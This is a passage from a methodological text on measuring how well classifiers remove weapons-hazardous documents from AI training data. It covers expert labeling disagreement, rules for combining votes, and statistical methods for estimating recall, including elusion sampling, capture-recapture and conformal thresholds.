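Two randomly chosen experts agreed on about 60% of the eight measures for a given project. Greene and colleagues don't correct this figure for chance. Experts endorsed 2.43 of the eight measures on average, or about 30%. Two people who each endorsed 30% of the measures at random would agree 0.3² + 0.7² = 58% of the time, so the experts agreed barely more often than chance. This is a rough estimate that assumes experts endorsed every measure at the same rate, and the full data would change it somewhat. Agreement was highest, at 81%, on whether to modify or stop a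 project, because few experts endorsed either step. On the other six measures it was 53%.

### What a small panel leaves out

Two of the eight experts who reviewed the insect project wanted to stop it. Greene and colleagues calculated how often a review panel would include nobody who held that view. US rules required at least five members, and if a quarter of all qualified experts would stop the project, the chance that five randomly chosen ones all disagree with them is

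(1 − 2/8)⁵ = 0.75⁵ = 23.7%

One expert in eight wanted to stop the psilocybin project, so the chance that a panel of five would include no such expert is 0.875⁵ = 51.3%. Greene and colleagues add that discussion tends to strengthen a view that everyone in a group already shares, so a panel that starts without a dissenter is unlikely to end up with one.

A panel of three experts would miss a view held by a quarter of experts 42% of the time (0.75³), and the developer would need 11 experts per document to bring that below 5%. These percentages are rough because the estimate of a quarter comes from only eight experts. If two of eight hold a view, the share among all experts could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 65%, and the chance that a panel of five would miss it could be anywhere from 85% to less than 1%.

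Greene and colleagues give several reasons why their study may overstate disagreement in practice. They chose four projects that had already raised concern, and iGEM's rules exclude the most dangerous pathogens, so none of the projects was obviously safe or obviously dangerous. Participants judged alone, whereas institutions use groups, and participants couldn't ask the project teams for more information. But counting the four possible answers about each measure as either for or against may have hidden some disagreement.

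The participants also judged the risk from a project's "knowledge, information, technology, or products", which is a broader question than whether one document should stay in a training set. Labelers using a good codebook would answer narrower questions and probably agree more. The study still gives reason to expect disagreement on borderline text, because none of the four projects involved an agent on the official lists, and labelers can't settle such cases by looking up the agent.

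### Three security experts on a four-level scale

Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026), in *CyberDualEval*, had experts use a detailed codebook, though in cybersecurity and not weapons science. They collected 430 software vulnerabilities and asked three security researchers to imagine the smallest working demonstration that each flaw is real. The experts then scored how much further work an attacker would need to misuse that demonstration:

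| Level | What the demonstration provides | Who could turn it into an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Proof that the flaw exists | An expert in developing attacks |
| 2 | A limited foothold | A seasoned vulnerability researcher |
| 3 | A dangerous capability that still needs adapting | An experienced security engineer |
| 4 | Direct misuse, or misuse after trivial changes | A competent engineer or even a basic operator |

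The instructions included worked examples, rules for doubtful cases, and a direction to ignore any stated purpose, such as research. The experts could also choose "uncertain", which they did for 24 of the 1,290 scores.

Alpha, calculated for an ordered scale, was 0.615 (95% confidence interval 0.560 to 0.665), and even the top of that interval is just below 0.67. Pairs of experts chose the same level in 52.5% of comparisons (652 of 1,242). But Saebo and colleagues mainly use the scale to separate safe demonstrations (levels 1 and 2) from risky ones (levels 3 and 4), and the experts agreed on that distinction in 82.4% of comparisons (1,023).

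The two percentages differ because in 371 pairs the experts chose different levels on the same side of the cut. These disagreements make up 63% of the total and would disappear with yes-or-no labels. A developer who only needs to decide whether to remove or keep a document can therefore tolerate a lot of disagreement about levels. In the other 219 pairs, the experts chose levels on opposite sides of the cut, so combining levels wouldn't resolve the disagreement. When one of three experts dissents, that expert disagrees with both of the others, which produces two disagreeing pairs. The 219 pairs therefore come from at least 110 of the 430 vulnerabilities, which means the experts split over "safe" and "risky" on more than a quarter of them.

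Chance also explains part of the higher percentage, since two labels produce more accidental matches than four. In the final labels, 157 vulnerabilities were safe and 273 were risky. Two experts choosing at random in those proportions would agree 53.6% of the time, which gives a kappa of roughly (0.824 − 0.536) / (1 − 0.536) = 0.62. This is almost the same as the alpha for the four levels, so switching to yes-or-no labels raised raw agreement by 30 points without noticeably improving agreement beyond chance.

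Saebo and colleagues tested the scale by giving two AI models the working demonstrations and asking them to build complete attacks. At level 4, the demonstrations raised the number of successful attacks from 15 to 26 out of 27 for one model and from 21 to 26 for the other. At level 3, they raised it from 14 to 17 and from 11 to 18, out of 24. Saebo and colleagues take this as support for the cutoff between levels 2 and 3. Nobody could responsibly run the equivalent test on documents about weapons, so developers have little besides expert judgment to show that the labels on those documents are sound.

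### Why experts disagree

Experts may disagree because one of them lacks a fact, because the codebook is unclear, or because they tolerate different amounts of risk. The abstract about dunmoor fever, the invented cattle disease, could cause all three kinds of disagreement. One expert marks it as hazardous because she thinks the microbe's survival time in a refrigerator is new information, while another doesn't because he knows that every veterinary handbook gives it. Two others disagree because the codebook describes a farmhand who wants to infect a neighbor's herd but doesn't specify whether he can ask a friend who is a vet. Another two agree on the facts and the rules, and both think the abstract would raise the farmhand's chance of success from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, but only one considers the increase serious.

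Experts can settle the first disagreement by looking up a fact and the second by improving the codebook. In *Assessing Questionable and Responsible Research Practices in Psychology Master's Theses*, two coders agreed 83% of the time on whether a thesis reported an effect size, with an alpha of 0.66. They disagreed mainly about whether a correlation counted, which one more sentence in the instructions could have settled. Greene and colleagues suspect a similar cause for the gap in ratings of the psilocybin project, which students rated 3.50 on average and experts 1.80. The two groups may have had different assumptions about whether making illegal drugs counts as dual use.

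Training can fail to reduce disagreement even when the cause is missing knowledge or vague rules. Martin and colleagues asked faculty and staff at a medical research center whether published papers involved "translational science", which improves how medical research is done, or "translational research", which moves a particular treatment forward. Ten of them judged 14 papers with only a short definition and reached a kappa of 0.61 on translational science. After a discussion, the same people used a detailed written procedure to judge another 14 papers. Their kappa fell to 0.33, although they felt more confident. Nine newcomers who used the procedure reached 0.18. The second set of papers may have been harder, so the result doesn't prove that the procedure reduced agreement, but the procedure plainly wasn't enough to make the judges agree reliably.

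In interviews, six participants who had often been in the minority, none of whom had a laboratory background, all said they found the laboratory papers hard to judge. They also didn't know how strictly to apply terms such as "new method". Martin and colleagues think more rounds of testing would have improved the procedure. Students in the iGEM study rated each project before and after answering the guided questions, and their average ratings didn't change, so filling in a form isn't enough by itself.

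Training can teach experts facts and rules, but not how much risk is acceptable. The developer has to decide that and write it into the codebook, for example by counting as hazardous any document that would save the farmhand more than a week of work. Experts can apply this threshold even if they would have chosen a different one, though they may still disagree about how much time a document would save. Greene and colleagues point to US rules on nuclear power, where the regulator sets a conservative level of risk that it assumes almost everyone would accept. They concede that the risk from biological research is much harder to model.

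To identify the cause of a disagreement, the developer can have experts note the reason for each label and the line of text behind it. The developer can also compare how often each expert chooses "hazardous". In the mostly harmless sample, each expert chose it in six of the 12 disagreements. If one expert had chosen it in 11, that expert would probably be applying a stricter standard, and the coordinator could find out whether the cause was a misread rule or a lower tolerance for risk.

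### Turning several labels into one

A majority vote is the simplest rule and requires no further work from the experts, but it discards minority views, including correct ones. If a quarter of all experts would call a document hazardous, a majority of three randomly chosen experts will do so only 16% of the time.

Saebo and colleagues used a variant for their four levels, taking the level that at least two of the three experts chose, or the rounded average if all three differed. This always gives the middle score, so a vulnerability scored 1, 2 and 4 ends up at level 2, which counts as safe, even though one expert thought it allowed direct misuse.

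Discussion to consensus can correct a factual mistake, because an expert who knows the relevant fact can tell the others. It also gives confident or senior members more influence. Greene and colleagues recommend that members first reflect in private, then share their views in full before anyone starts to argue. The panel may also fail to reach consensus. Martin and colleagues describe an earlier panel that had to sort 26 research proposals into two categories with at most one dissenter. It failed to agree on 14 of them, and the later analysis used only the other 12. A hazard test set that excluded documents without consensus would lose its borderline documents.

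A senior adjudicator decides quickly and perhaps more consistently than changing groups of experts. *Protection Is Not One Event* and *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* both sent disagreements to a third person outside the original pair. When experts disagree because they tolerate different levels of risk, the final label reflects the adjudicator's tolerance. That is acceptable if the adjudicator applies a standard the developer has published, but otherwise one person's unstated preference becomes the ground truth.

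A developer most concerned about missing hazardous documents could label a document hazardous if any expert does. This rule keeps the label when only one specialist recognizes a danger, but it also keeps every careless false alarm. If three experts each wrongly mark 2% of harmless documents, and their errors are independent, the rule will mislabel 5.9% of those documents. In a test set of 10,000 documents with 500 hazardous ones, that is about 560 false labels, more than the number of real hazards. The number of documents labeled hazardous also depends on the size of the panel, since adding a fourth expert can increase it but never reduce it.

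The developer can also keep every vote and give each document a weight equal to the share of experts who called it hazardous. This records the disagreement, although three votes are a crude measure of what the whole profession thinks.

The ten invented documents below show how much the choice matters. Three experts vote on each one, and H means "hazardous". They then discuss their disagreements and reach a consensus. Separately, a senior expert who hasn't heard the discussion decides the documents with split votes.

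| Document | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C | After discussion | Senior expert | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | H | H | H | H | H | Removed |
| 2 | H | H | H | H | H | Removed |
| 3 | H | H | – | H | H | Removed |
| 4 | H | – | H | H | – | Removed |
| 5 | – | H | H | H | H | Kept |
| 6 | H | – | – | H | H | Kept |
| 7 | – | H | – | – | – | Kept |
| 8 | – | – | H | – | – | Kept |
| 9 | – | – | – | – | – | Removed |
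| 10 | – | – | – | – | – | Kept |

Each expert marks five documents, so none is stricter than the others overall. Their raw agreement, averaged over the three pairs, is 60%, and alpha is 0.23. The filter removes the same five documents whatever the experts decide, but its recall depends on the rule:

| Rule | Hazardous documents | Of these, removed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous votes only, with split documents dropped | 2 | 2 | 100% |
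| Majority vote | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| Discussion to consensus | 6 | 4 | 67% |
| Weighted by share of votes | 5.0 | 3.33 | 67% |
| Senior expert decides split votes | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| Any single "hazardous" vote | 8 | 4 | 50% |

In the weighted row, documents 1 and 2 count fully, documents 3 to 5 count two thirds each, and documents 6 to 8 count one third each.

Recall ranges from 50% to 100% depending on the labeling rule, even though the filter and the experts' original votes stay the same. It falls as the rule labels more doubtful documents hazardous, because this filter, probably like most, catches obvious hazards better than doubtful ones. The majority vote and the senior expert each label five documents hazardous, but the filter's recall differs between them because they don't choose the same five.

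A filter's measured recall depends on how the developer counts documents that experts disagree about. Suppose three experts label a large test set, and 350 documents get three hazardous votes, 150 get two and 200 get one. The filter removes 340, 110 and 90 of them, respectively. Recall is 450/500 = 90% by majority vote, 540/700 = 77% if any vote counts, and 340/350 = 97% if the developer drops the split documents. A developer who reports only "90% recall on expert-labeled documents" leaves out how split votes were counted, a choice that could have changed the figure by 13 points.

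The most useful approach is to record the experts' independent votes first, let them discuss only factual mistakes and unclear rules, and publish the filter's recall under both the majority rule and the any-vote rule. A small gap between the two figures means the choice of rule hardly matters, while a large gap means the filter is weak on the documents that experts find hard to judge. The any-vote figure requires three experts to read every document, because the cheaper two-reader design misses documents that only the third expert would have marked.

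## Choosing which documents to label

Even if experts label every document correctly, the measured recall can be misleading if the developer gives them an unrepresentative set of documents. Known hazardous documents, such as the WMDP papers, are the easiest to collect, but a test set of them measures recall only on similar papers.

Suppose the 40,000 hazardous documents in the invented corpus consist of 8,000 journal papers and 32,000 documents of other kinds, such as forum posts, scanned manuals and lecture notes. The filter removes 7,840 of the papers (98%) and 28,160 of the others (88%), for the same total as before, 36,000 (90%). A developer who tests it on 500 known papers will report a recall of about 98%, and testing it on 5,000 papers would make that estimate more precise but still wrong. Weighting the two kinds of document would correct the figure, but the developer would first have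 to know how many hazardous forum posts and manuals the corpus contains.

How the developer finds the test documents can also favor the filter, as it did when O'Brien's team scored its blocklist on web documents that the blocklist had already flagged. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) study this problem for any filter that has to catch nearly everything of some kind, in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*. In their analysis, the hazardous documents in a test set must be a random sample of all hazardous documents, but those found among the removed documents are not. They also prove that labels on removed documents can't put an upper limit on the number of hazardous documents the filter missed.

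### What a clean random sample proves

A random sample of the corpus avoids this bias, but it contains almost no hazardous documents. At a prevalence of 0.01%, 10,000 random documents include one hazardous document on average. To collect 500, an expert would have to read about five million documents, which at six minutes each would take about 250 years of full-time work.

Researchers have the same difficulty with harmless subjects. *DEMUN* (2026) describes a search for music notation in 4 million page images. A first filter tagged about 100,000 pages, of which about 1,500 contained notation. The researchers note that they would have had to check all 4 million pages to count the ones the filter missed. Yet music notation was nearly four times as common in their collection as hazardous documents are in the invented corpus.

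Sampling only the kept documents hardly helps, because the filter keeps 99% of the corpus. Only one kept document in 99,000 is hazardous, so experts who read 10,000 random kept documents have about a 90% chance of finding none. If they find none, the "rule of three" gives the largest number of misses that is still plausible.

Let p be the share of kept documents that are hazardous. A random kept document is harmless with probability 1 − p, so n of them are all harmless with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The rule finds the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

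(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. If the real share were higher than 3/n, a clean sample would occur less than 5% of the time. The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the share is at most 3/n.

With 10,000 clean readings, up to 3 in 10,000 kept documents could still be hazardous. That is 0.0003 × 396,000,000 = 118,800 documents, compared with the 4,000 that the filter really missed. The lowest recall that the developer can't rule out is

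36,000 / (36,000 + 118,800) = 23%

The true recall is 90%, but a developer who extrapolated from the sample would claim 100%, because the experts found no misses. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, warns about this false impression of perfect recall. He also notes that people who evaluate their own searches have a perverse incentive to keep the sample small, since a smaller sample is less likely to contain a miss.

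Even 23% is too high, because it assumes the developer knows that the filter removed 36,000 hazardous documents. In practice, experts would have to estimate that number too. If they read 2,000 of the 4 million removed documents, they would find about 18 hazardous ones, which would show with 95% confidence only that the filter removed at least about 23,000 hazardous documents. The guaranteed recall would then drop to about 16%. The calculations below treat the 36,000 as known.

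### Elusion tests in legal review

Lawyers have dealt with this problem for years. When a company has to hand over all the documents relevant to a lawsuit, its lawyers use keyword searches or classifiers to select them from a collection that may contain millions. To check for misses, they run an "elusion test", in which reviewers read a random sample of the rejected documents. The share of the sample that is relevant is called the elusion.

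According to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021), 2,399 documents are enough to estimate elusion to within two percentage points at 95% confidence, which led to "an odd fixation on the number 2399" in the legal world. That margin is too wide for the invented corpus, where 2% of the kept documents is nearly 8 million, about 200 times the number of hazardous documents. Even if a sample of 2,399 contained no hazardous documents, the rule of three would guarantee a recall of only 7%.

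Grossman and Cormack (2021), in *The eDiscovery Medicine Show*, a polemic about the legal-review industry, argue that such samples give only a coarse estimate of recall, which may expose a major failure but can't guarantee success. They also accuse vendors of measuring only one stage of the process. In their example, a vendor could report the classifier's 80% recall even though the keyword search, classifier and human review together find only 42% of the relevant documents. An elusion test of a weapons filter should therefore sample from everything the whole filter kept, including documents that never reached the classifier.

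Elusion tests work much better when the target is common. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari give an example with 100,000 sentences, of which a filter selects 30,000. Reviewers read 300 of the 70,000 rejected sentences and find nothing relevant, which implies that the filter missed at most 853 relevant sentences. They also read 500 of the selected sentences and find 100 relevant ones, which implies that the filter caught at least 4,983. With these 800 readings, they can guarantee a recall of at least 4,983 / (4,983 + 853) = 85%. About 6% of the sentences in their example are relevant, 600 times the prevalence in the invented corpus. The result is also fragile, since a single relevant sentence among the 300 would raise the limit on misses from 853 to 1,287.

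To show that the filter's recall on the invented corpus is at least 90%, experts would have to read about 297,000 kept documents without finding a hazardous one. The filter would probably fail this test even though its recall is 90%, because a sample of that size would contain, on average, three of the 4,000 hazardous documents it missed.

Choosing documents more cleverly can't reduce the number to label by much. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove a minimum for any procedure that is valid wherever the misses are and that nearly always passes a perfect filter. With an error rate of 5% on each requirement, the minimum here is about 89,000 documents on average. In the proof, they imagine 4,000 hazardous documents hidden at random among the 396 million. Someone who has read far fewer than 99,000 of the documents will probably have found no hazardous ones, so their labels will be the same as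 if the filter were perfect.

### Sampling by classifier score

The classifier's scores can help locate the misses. Suppose the 400,000 kept documents that scored just under the threshold contain 3,600 of the 4,000 misses, a rate of 0.9%. If the developer still has experts read 10,000 documents in total, but draws 2,000 from this band and 8,000 from the other 395.6 million kept documents, the experts would find about 18 hazardous documents in the band and probably none elsewhere.

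These counts can't simply be added together. Eighteen hazardous documents in 10,000 readings would suggest more than 700,000 misses, because the experts read the band far more intensively than the rest. The weighted estimator, which Webber sets out, scales up each group (or "stratum") separately. If a stratum s contains Nₛ documents and experts find rₛ hazardous ones among the nₛ that they read, then

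estimated hazardous documents in s = Nₛ × rₛ / nₛ

estimated recall = R / (R + M)

where R is the sum of these estimates over the strata that the filter removed, and M is the sum over the strata that it kept. The filter's scores are thus:

| Stratum | Documents | Read | Found hazardous | Estimated hazardous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 4,000,000 | – | – | 36,000 (taken as known) |
| Kept, just under the threshold | 400,000 | 2,000 | 18 | 3,600 |
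| Kept, lower scores | 395,600,000 | 8,000 | 0 | 0 |

The estimated recall is 36,000 / 39,600 = 91%, very close to the true value. The estimate of misses in the band is also fairly good, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2,100 to 5,700.

The guaranteed recall, however, falls from 23% to about 19%, because the developer used 2,000 readings on a band that makes up a thousandth of the kept documents. By the rule of three, 8,000 clean readings still allow up to 3/8,000 × 395,600,000 ≈ 148,000 misses among the lower-scoring documents, which gives a recall of 36,000 / (36,000 + 3,600 + 148,000) ≈ 19%. This figure treats the 3,600 as exact, and it drops to about 16% if the developer wants 95% confidence in the limits for both strata at once.

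A developer who wants to report a higher recall has to assume something about the lower-scoring documents. The table shows the recall under several assumptions, and how often 8,000 readings would come out clean under each:

| Hazardous share of the lower-scoring documents | Misses among them | Recall | Chance of 8,000 clean readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 (about the true rate) | 396 | 90% | 99% |
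| 1 in 100,000 | 3,956 | 83% | 92% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 39,560 | 45% | 45% |
| 3 in 8,000 | 148,350 | 19% | 5% |

The 8,000 readings barely help to distinguish the first two rows and are only weak evidence against the third. Among documents that the classifier handles well, hazardous ones plausibly become rarer as scores fall, so a rate of 0.9% just under the threshold would suggest almost none far below it. But a manual full of scanning errors, or a text in a language that the classifier handles badly, could score near zero however hazardous it is.

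In a two-stage filter, documents that the keyword search doesn't flag get no classifier score. The developer can run the classifier on a large random sample of them, which takes some computing, and have experts read the highest-scoring ones. Otherwise, the unflagged documents belong in their own stratum.

The weighted estimate can also be too high on average when the samples are small. In one of Webber's examples, a search retrieves 2,000 documents, including 1,000 of the 4,000 relevant ones, a recall of 25%. Reviewers read 100 of the retrieved documents and 100 of the 100,000 others. Over many repetitions, the estimate averages 31%. The second sample typically contains only about three relevant documents, and when it happens to contain one or none, the estimate jumps toward 100%. An equally unlikely sample with too many relevant documents lowers the estimate much less.

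A developer can't use the same labeled sample both to improve a filter and to certify it. If the developer reads the 18 misses and adds keywords to catch them, the filter will do better on those 18 than on unread misses. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari require the developer to finalize the filter before seeing the labels and to draw a new sample after any change that the labels prompted. A developer who is undecided about the threshold can choose several in advance. Testing ten filters at once raises the clean sample needed to show a miss share below 1% from 299 to 528 documents per filter. The developer can avoid this increase by also setting the target in advance, testing the filters in order from the one that removes the most to the one that removes the least, and stopping at the first failure.

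### Looking for misses in the low-scoring remainder

#### A second filter

A developer can run a second filter over the documents the first one kept and have experts read a sample of what it flags. Every hazardous document they find is one the first filter missed. If the two filters are independent, the developer can also estimate how many hazardous documents both missed, with a method ecologists use to count fish. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back. If a tenth of the next catch have marks, the first catch was probably about a tenth of all the fish in the lake.

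This is capture-recapture. Suppose filter A catches a hazardous documents, filter B catches b, and both catch m of them. Then

total hazardous documents ≈ a × b / m

recall of A ≈ m / b

The formula is valid only if B is as likely to catch a document that A missed as one that A caught. In the invented corpus, A catches 36,000 of the 40,000 hazardous documents. Suppose B catches 32,000. The estimate of A's recall depends on which ones they are:

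| | B is independent of A | B tends to miss what A misses |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous documents that both catch | 28,800 | 31,600 |
| Hazardous documents that only B catches | 3,200 | 400 |
| Estimated total | 40,000 | 36,456 |
| Estimated recall of A | 90% | 99% |

The method makes A look nearly perfect if B shares its weaknesses, as two filters that look for the same vocabulary in the same text usually do. *DEMUN* retrained its first filter with a different random seed, then counted how many of about 1,500 known pages of music the new version missed. It describes the result as an estimate of only the "non-systematic" misses, because both versions learned from the same examples and would overlook the same unfamiliar kinds of page. If the developer builds B specifically to catch what A misses, the method makes A look worse than it is.

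A second classifier can be useful even if it was trained on the same labels as the first. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on training a large language model, describes two such classifiers, with 0.5 billion and 8 billion parameters, that select factual documents for pretraining data. Their overall scores were similar, but they ranked documents quite differently. Adding documents that the larger classifier scored above 0.8 gave the most consistent improvements in the trained model's test results, so the smaller classifier had evidently been rejecting useful text. The developer of a weapons filter could similarly look for documents that a larger classifier flags as hazardous and the deployed one lets through. In the report's project, running the larger classifier over the entire corpus would have taken more than 200,000 GPU-hours, so the filter's developer might run it on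 a random sample of kept documents instead.

Similar estimates can be made from more than two searches. In its usual form, Chao's estimator adds f₁²/(2f₂) to the number of documents found, where f₁ is the number found by exactly one search and f₂ the number found by exactly two. If 300 hazardous documents turned up in exactly one search and 150 in exactly two, an estimated 300 more remain unfound. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) applies two versions of the estimator to decide when reviewers have found enough relevant documents to stop reading, and both performed well in simulations. But the estimate tends to be too low when some documents are much harder to find than others, which is the main worry with hazardous text.

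#### Pooling

Researchers who compare search engines have long used several systems to find documents for labeling. The Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology founded in 1992, gives research teams the same document collection and search tasks. Assessors judge only each participating system's top-ranked documents, a method called pooling, and the organizers count every document outside this pool as irrelevant.

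Three developers of weapons filters could do the same. Each would run its classifier over a shared corpus and submit the 5,000 highest-scoring documents, and experts would label the pool of at most 15,000. The developers could then compare their filters fairly, using the same documents and labels. Grossman and Cormack argue that the purpose of recall is to compare methods under the same conditions. They don't think TREC-style results can establish how well any particular search has done.

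The main weakness of pooling here is that it leaves out hazardous documents that no classifier ranks highly, and the test set then counts them as harmless. This overstates every filter's recall. A better, later filter that catches such documents may score lower on precision, because the test set counts them as false positives. Experts can reduce the problem by also reading a random sample from outside the pool. Webber notes that when several searches cover one collection, the overlaps between their results make natural strata, so a developer could draw separate samples from the documents flagged by one filter, by two filters and by none.

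#### Planted documents

A developer can also insert documents with known labels into the corpus and count how many the filter removes. This takes more work than running the classifier on them directly, but it also tests the earlier steps, such as extracting text from PDF files, detecting the language and splitting long documents. The developer has to keep track of the planted documents and delete any that remain before training. Planting proxy documents is safer than planting hazardous ones.

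The planted documents should include disguised ones. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari describe a stress test that starts with known relevant documents and generates variants by a method fixed in advance, such as paraphrasing, misspelling or simulating scanning errors. They measure how many documents have at least one variant that escapes the filter, and the average share of a document's variants that escape. Suppose a developer makes three variants of each of 300 documents, and the filter misses 36 of the 900 variants. If those 36 come from 30 documents, the average escape rate is 4%, but 10% of the documents can get through in some form. The second figure matters more if the developer expects several copies of the same text on the web.

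Tests on generated variants cover only the kinds of variant that the developer chose to generate. For the results to apply to hazardous documents in general, the originals must also be a random sample of such documents, which the developer doesn't have. If the filter removes all 300 originals, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that it misses no more than about 1% of documents of that kind. Testing the filter on 300 journal papers rewritten as forum posts gives some idea of how it handles informal language, but real forum posts may cover different subjects.

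#### Searching by source or genre

Experts often know where hazardous text is likely to be, even when a classifier fails to detect it. They can list websites, archives and genres, such as old technical manuals, patents and doctoral theses. The developer can then find the documents from these sources in the corpus and check which ones the filter kept.

*Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) tested filters for computer code and mathematics in this way. People chose 30 web addresses for code and 42 for mathematics, which accounted for 330,934 and 16,199 documents in a sample of 104 million web pages. A simple classifier found only 25.2% of the code pages. Another could find 98.5% of the mathematics pages, but only by keeping nearly half of all the pages. Labeling pages by web address means experts don't have to label them one by one, but a contact page on a mathematics site may count as mathematics, and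 the filter isn't tested on sites that nobody listed.

*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* reports a similar check that starts from search results. Of the useful pages among the top five results, 35% survived into the final training data, 24% were in the raw corpus but were discarded by the selection process, and 41% had never been in the corpus. The selection process therefore kept about 59% of the useful pages in the raw corpus. The developer of a weapons filter could similarly search for the subjects in the codebook and check what happened to each result, though a search engine misses some pages and tends to favor popular ones.

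In the invented corpus, 400 of the 395.6 million lower-scoring documents are misses. Suppose 300 of the misses come from one archive of badly scanned manuals, from which the filter kept 200,000 documents. If an expert suggests the archive, reading 2,000 of those documents will find about three hazardous ones. A random sample of 2,000 lower-scoring documents would include a hazardous one about once in 500 tries. The discovery adds 300 to the estimated misses and lowers estimated recall from 91% to 90%. The 19% guarantee hardly changes, because the other 395.4 million lower-scoring documents are as poorly sampled as before.

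### A guaranteed miss rate from a few known hazards

Companies that make DNA to order check orders for hazardous sequences, usually by comparing them with lists of known ones. Hasan (2026), in *CRC-Screen*, uses only 51 to 58 known hazards to set the threshold of such a screen so that the expected share of missed hazards stays below a chosen limit. The same procedure could set the threshold of a text classifier.

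Hasan took 200 toxins and 400 harmless proteins from UniProt, a public database that describes each protein's name, organism, keywords and function. The screen scores a protein in three ways: how closely its sequence resembles known toxins, how hazardous five language models rate its description, and how closely that description resembles those of known toxins. A formula fitted to some of the proteins combines the three scores into one. Hasan then uses a statistical method called Conformal Risk Control to choose the threshold from "calibration" hazards that were not used to fit the formula.

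Let n be the number of calibration hazards, k the number that score below the threshold, and α the highest acceptable miss rate. The method picks the highest threshold for which

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 55 calibration hazards and a 5% limit on the chance of missing a new hazard, the screen may miss one of the 55 but not two. If a new hazard comes from the same source as the 55, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 56. When the screen misses one calibration hazard, a new hazard falls below the threshold only if its score is one of the two lowest, which has a probability of at most 2/56, or 3.6%. Missing two would raise that bound to 3/56, or 5.4%, which is over the limit.

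The number of known hazards limits how low α can go. Even if the screen catches all 55, the formula gives 1/56, or about 1.8%. To guarantee a miss rate of at most 0.1%, Hasan would need at least 999 calibration hazards. The guarantee is also weaker than one from the rule of three, because it describes the average over many possible sets of calibration hazards, and the miss rate with any one set can be higher. By comparison, if a developer tests a fixed filter on 55 random hazards and it catches them all, the 95% confidence limit on its miss rate is 5.3%.

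Lowering a screen's miss rate can cause many false alarms. When Hasan used sequence similarity alone and tested the screen on toxins from unfamiliar groups of organisms, a low miss rate required a threshold so low that the screen flagged every harmless protein.

The ranking argument fails if new hazards differ from the calibration hazards. To test this, Hasan ran the full screen ten times, each time leaving out one family of organisms, such as pit vipers or tarantulas, and then screening that family's toxins. The screen missed none of the 138 toxins and wrongly flagged one harmless protein. But the guaranteed limit on the miss rate is much weaker than this result. Hasan adds a term for how far the new proteins' scores differ from those of the calibration set, which raises the limit from 5% to between 24% and 49%, depending on the family. Even these limits aren't firm, because Hasan describes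 the added term as a rough approximation, not an upper bound. Calculating the term also requires scores for the new family, which a company wouldn't have for a kind of hazard it had never seen.

The zero misses are limited evidence that the screen works. The smallest family had only five toxins, and a screen that missed 45% of such toxins would still catch all five about one time in 20. Hasan used a single random split of the data, and the instructions to the language models named a few well-known toxins, some of which may belong to the families left out. The labels may be a more serious problem. Hasan counts a protein as hazardous if the database gives it the keyword "Toxin", and the descriptions given to the screen include the protein's keywords. Hasan doesn't mention removing that keyword in the main text, and if it was left in, the screen's input contained the label.

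A developer with 500 known hazardous papers could use the method to set a text classifier's threshold. To keep the expected miss rate on new papers of the same kind below 5%, the developer could choose a threshold at which the classifier misses at most 24 of the 500. The guarantee wouldn't cover the forum posts, scanned manuals and lecture notes that make up four fifths of the hazardous documents in the invented corpus.

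## How labeling errors distort precision and recall

The calculations for sampling the invented corpus assumed that experts label every document correctly. In practice, experts mark some harmless documents as hazardous, and the share of harmless documents they mark this way is their false-alarm rate. They also overlook some hazardous documents, and the share of hazardous documents they overlook is their miss rate.

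Both rates can be high among trained readers. *Error rates of human reviewers during abstract screening in systematic reviews* (Wang, Nayfeh and colleagues, 2020) examined 25 reviews of medical research in which pairs of reviewers independently read 139,467 abstracts. An abstract went on to a full reading if either reviewer wanted it. Wang and colleagues counted a reviewer's decision as an error if it didn't match the final list of studies. The error rate was 10.76% and ranged from 5.76% to 21.11% between fields.

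More than half of these errors were probably false alarms. About 18.1% of the abstracts passed the screening, but only 5.5% made the final list. Each of the other 12.6% got a wrong vote from at least one of its two reviewers, so false alarms made up at least 6.3% of all decisions. Some were unavoidable, because some abstracts don't contain enough information to decide. Experts should raise far fewer false alarms on ordinary web pages, most of which look nothing like a weapons document.

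### False alarms on a rare target

Suppose a reader wrongly marks 0.5% of harmless documents, which would be an excellent result in the medical study. In a random sample of 10,000 documents that the filter kept, the reader marks about 50 harmless ones. The sample probably contains no hazardous documents at all. Scaled up to all 396 million kept documents, the 50 marks imply 1.98 million misses, and recall appears to be

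36,000 / (36,000 + 1,980,000) = 1.8%

The filter's true recall is 90%. A far more careful reader would still distort the result, even if that reader recognized every hazardous document:

| Harmless documents the reader wrongly marks | Marks in 10,000 kept documents, on average | Implied misses | Apparent recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 4,000 | 90% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.2 | 7,960 | 82% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.1 | 43,600 | 45% |
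| 1 in 1,000 | 10.1 | 400,000 | 8% |
| 1 in 200 | 50.1 | 1,984,000 | 1.8% |

Among the documents the filter keeps, harmless ones outnumber hazardous ones by about 99,000 to 1. If labelers mark more than about 1 in 99,000 of the harmless ones as hazardous, these false misses will outnumber the filter's real misses.

When a reader labels harmless documents as hazardous, the filter's precision looks higher than it is. If a reader labels 2,000 of the documents a filter removed, correctly marks the roughly 18 that are hazardous, and wrongly marks ten others, precision appears to be 1.4% when it is 0.9%.

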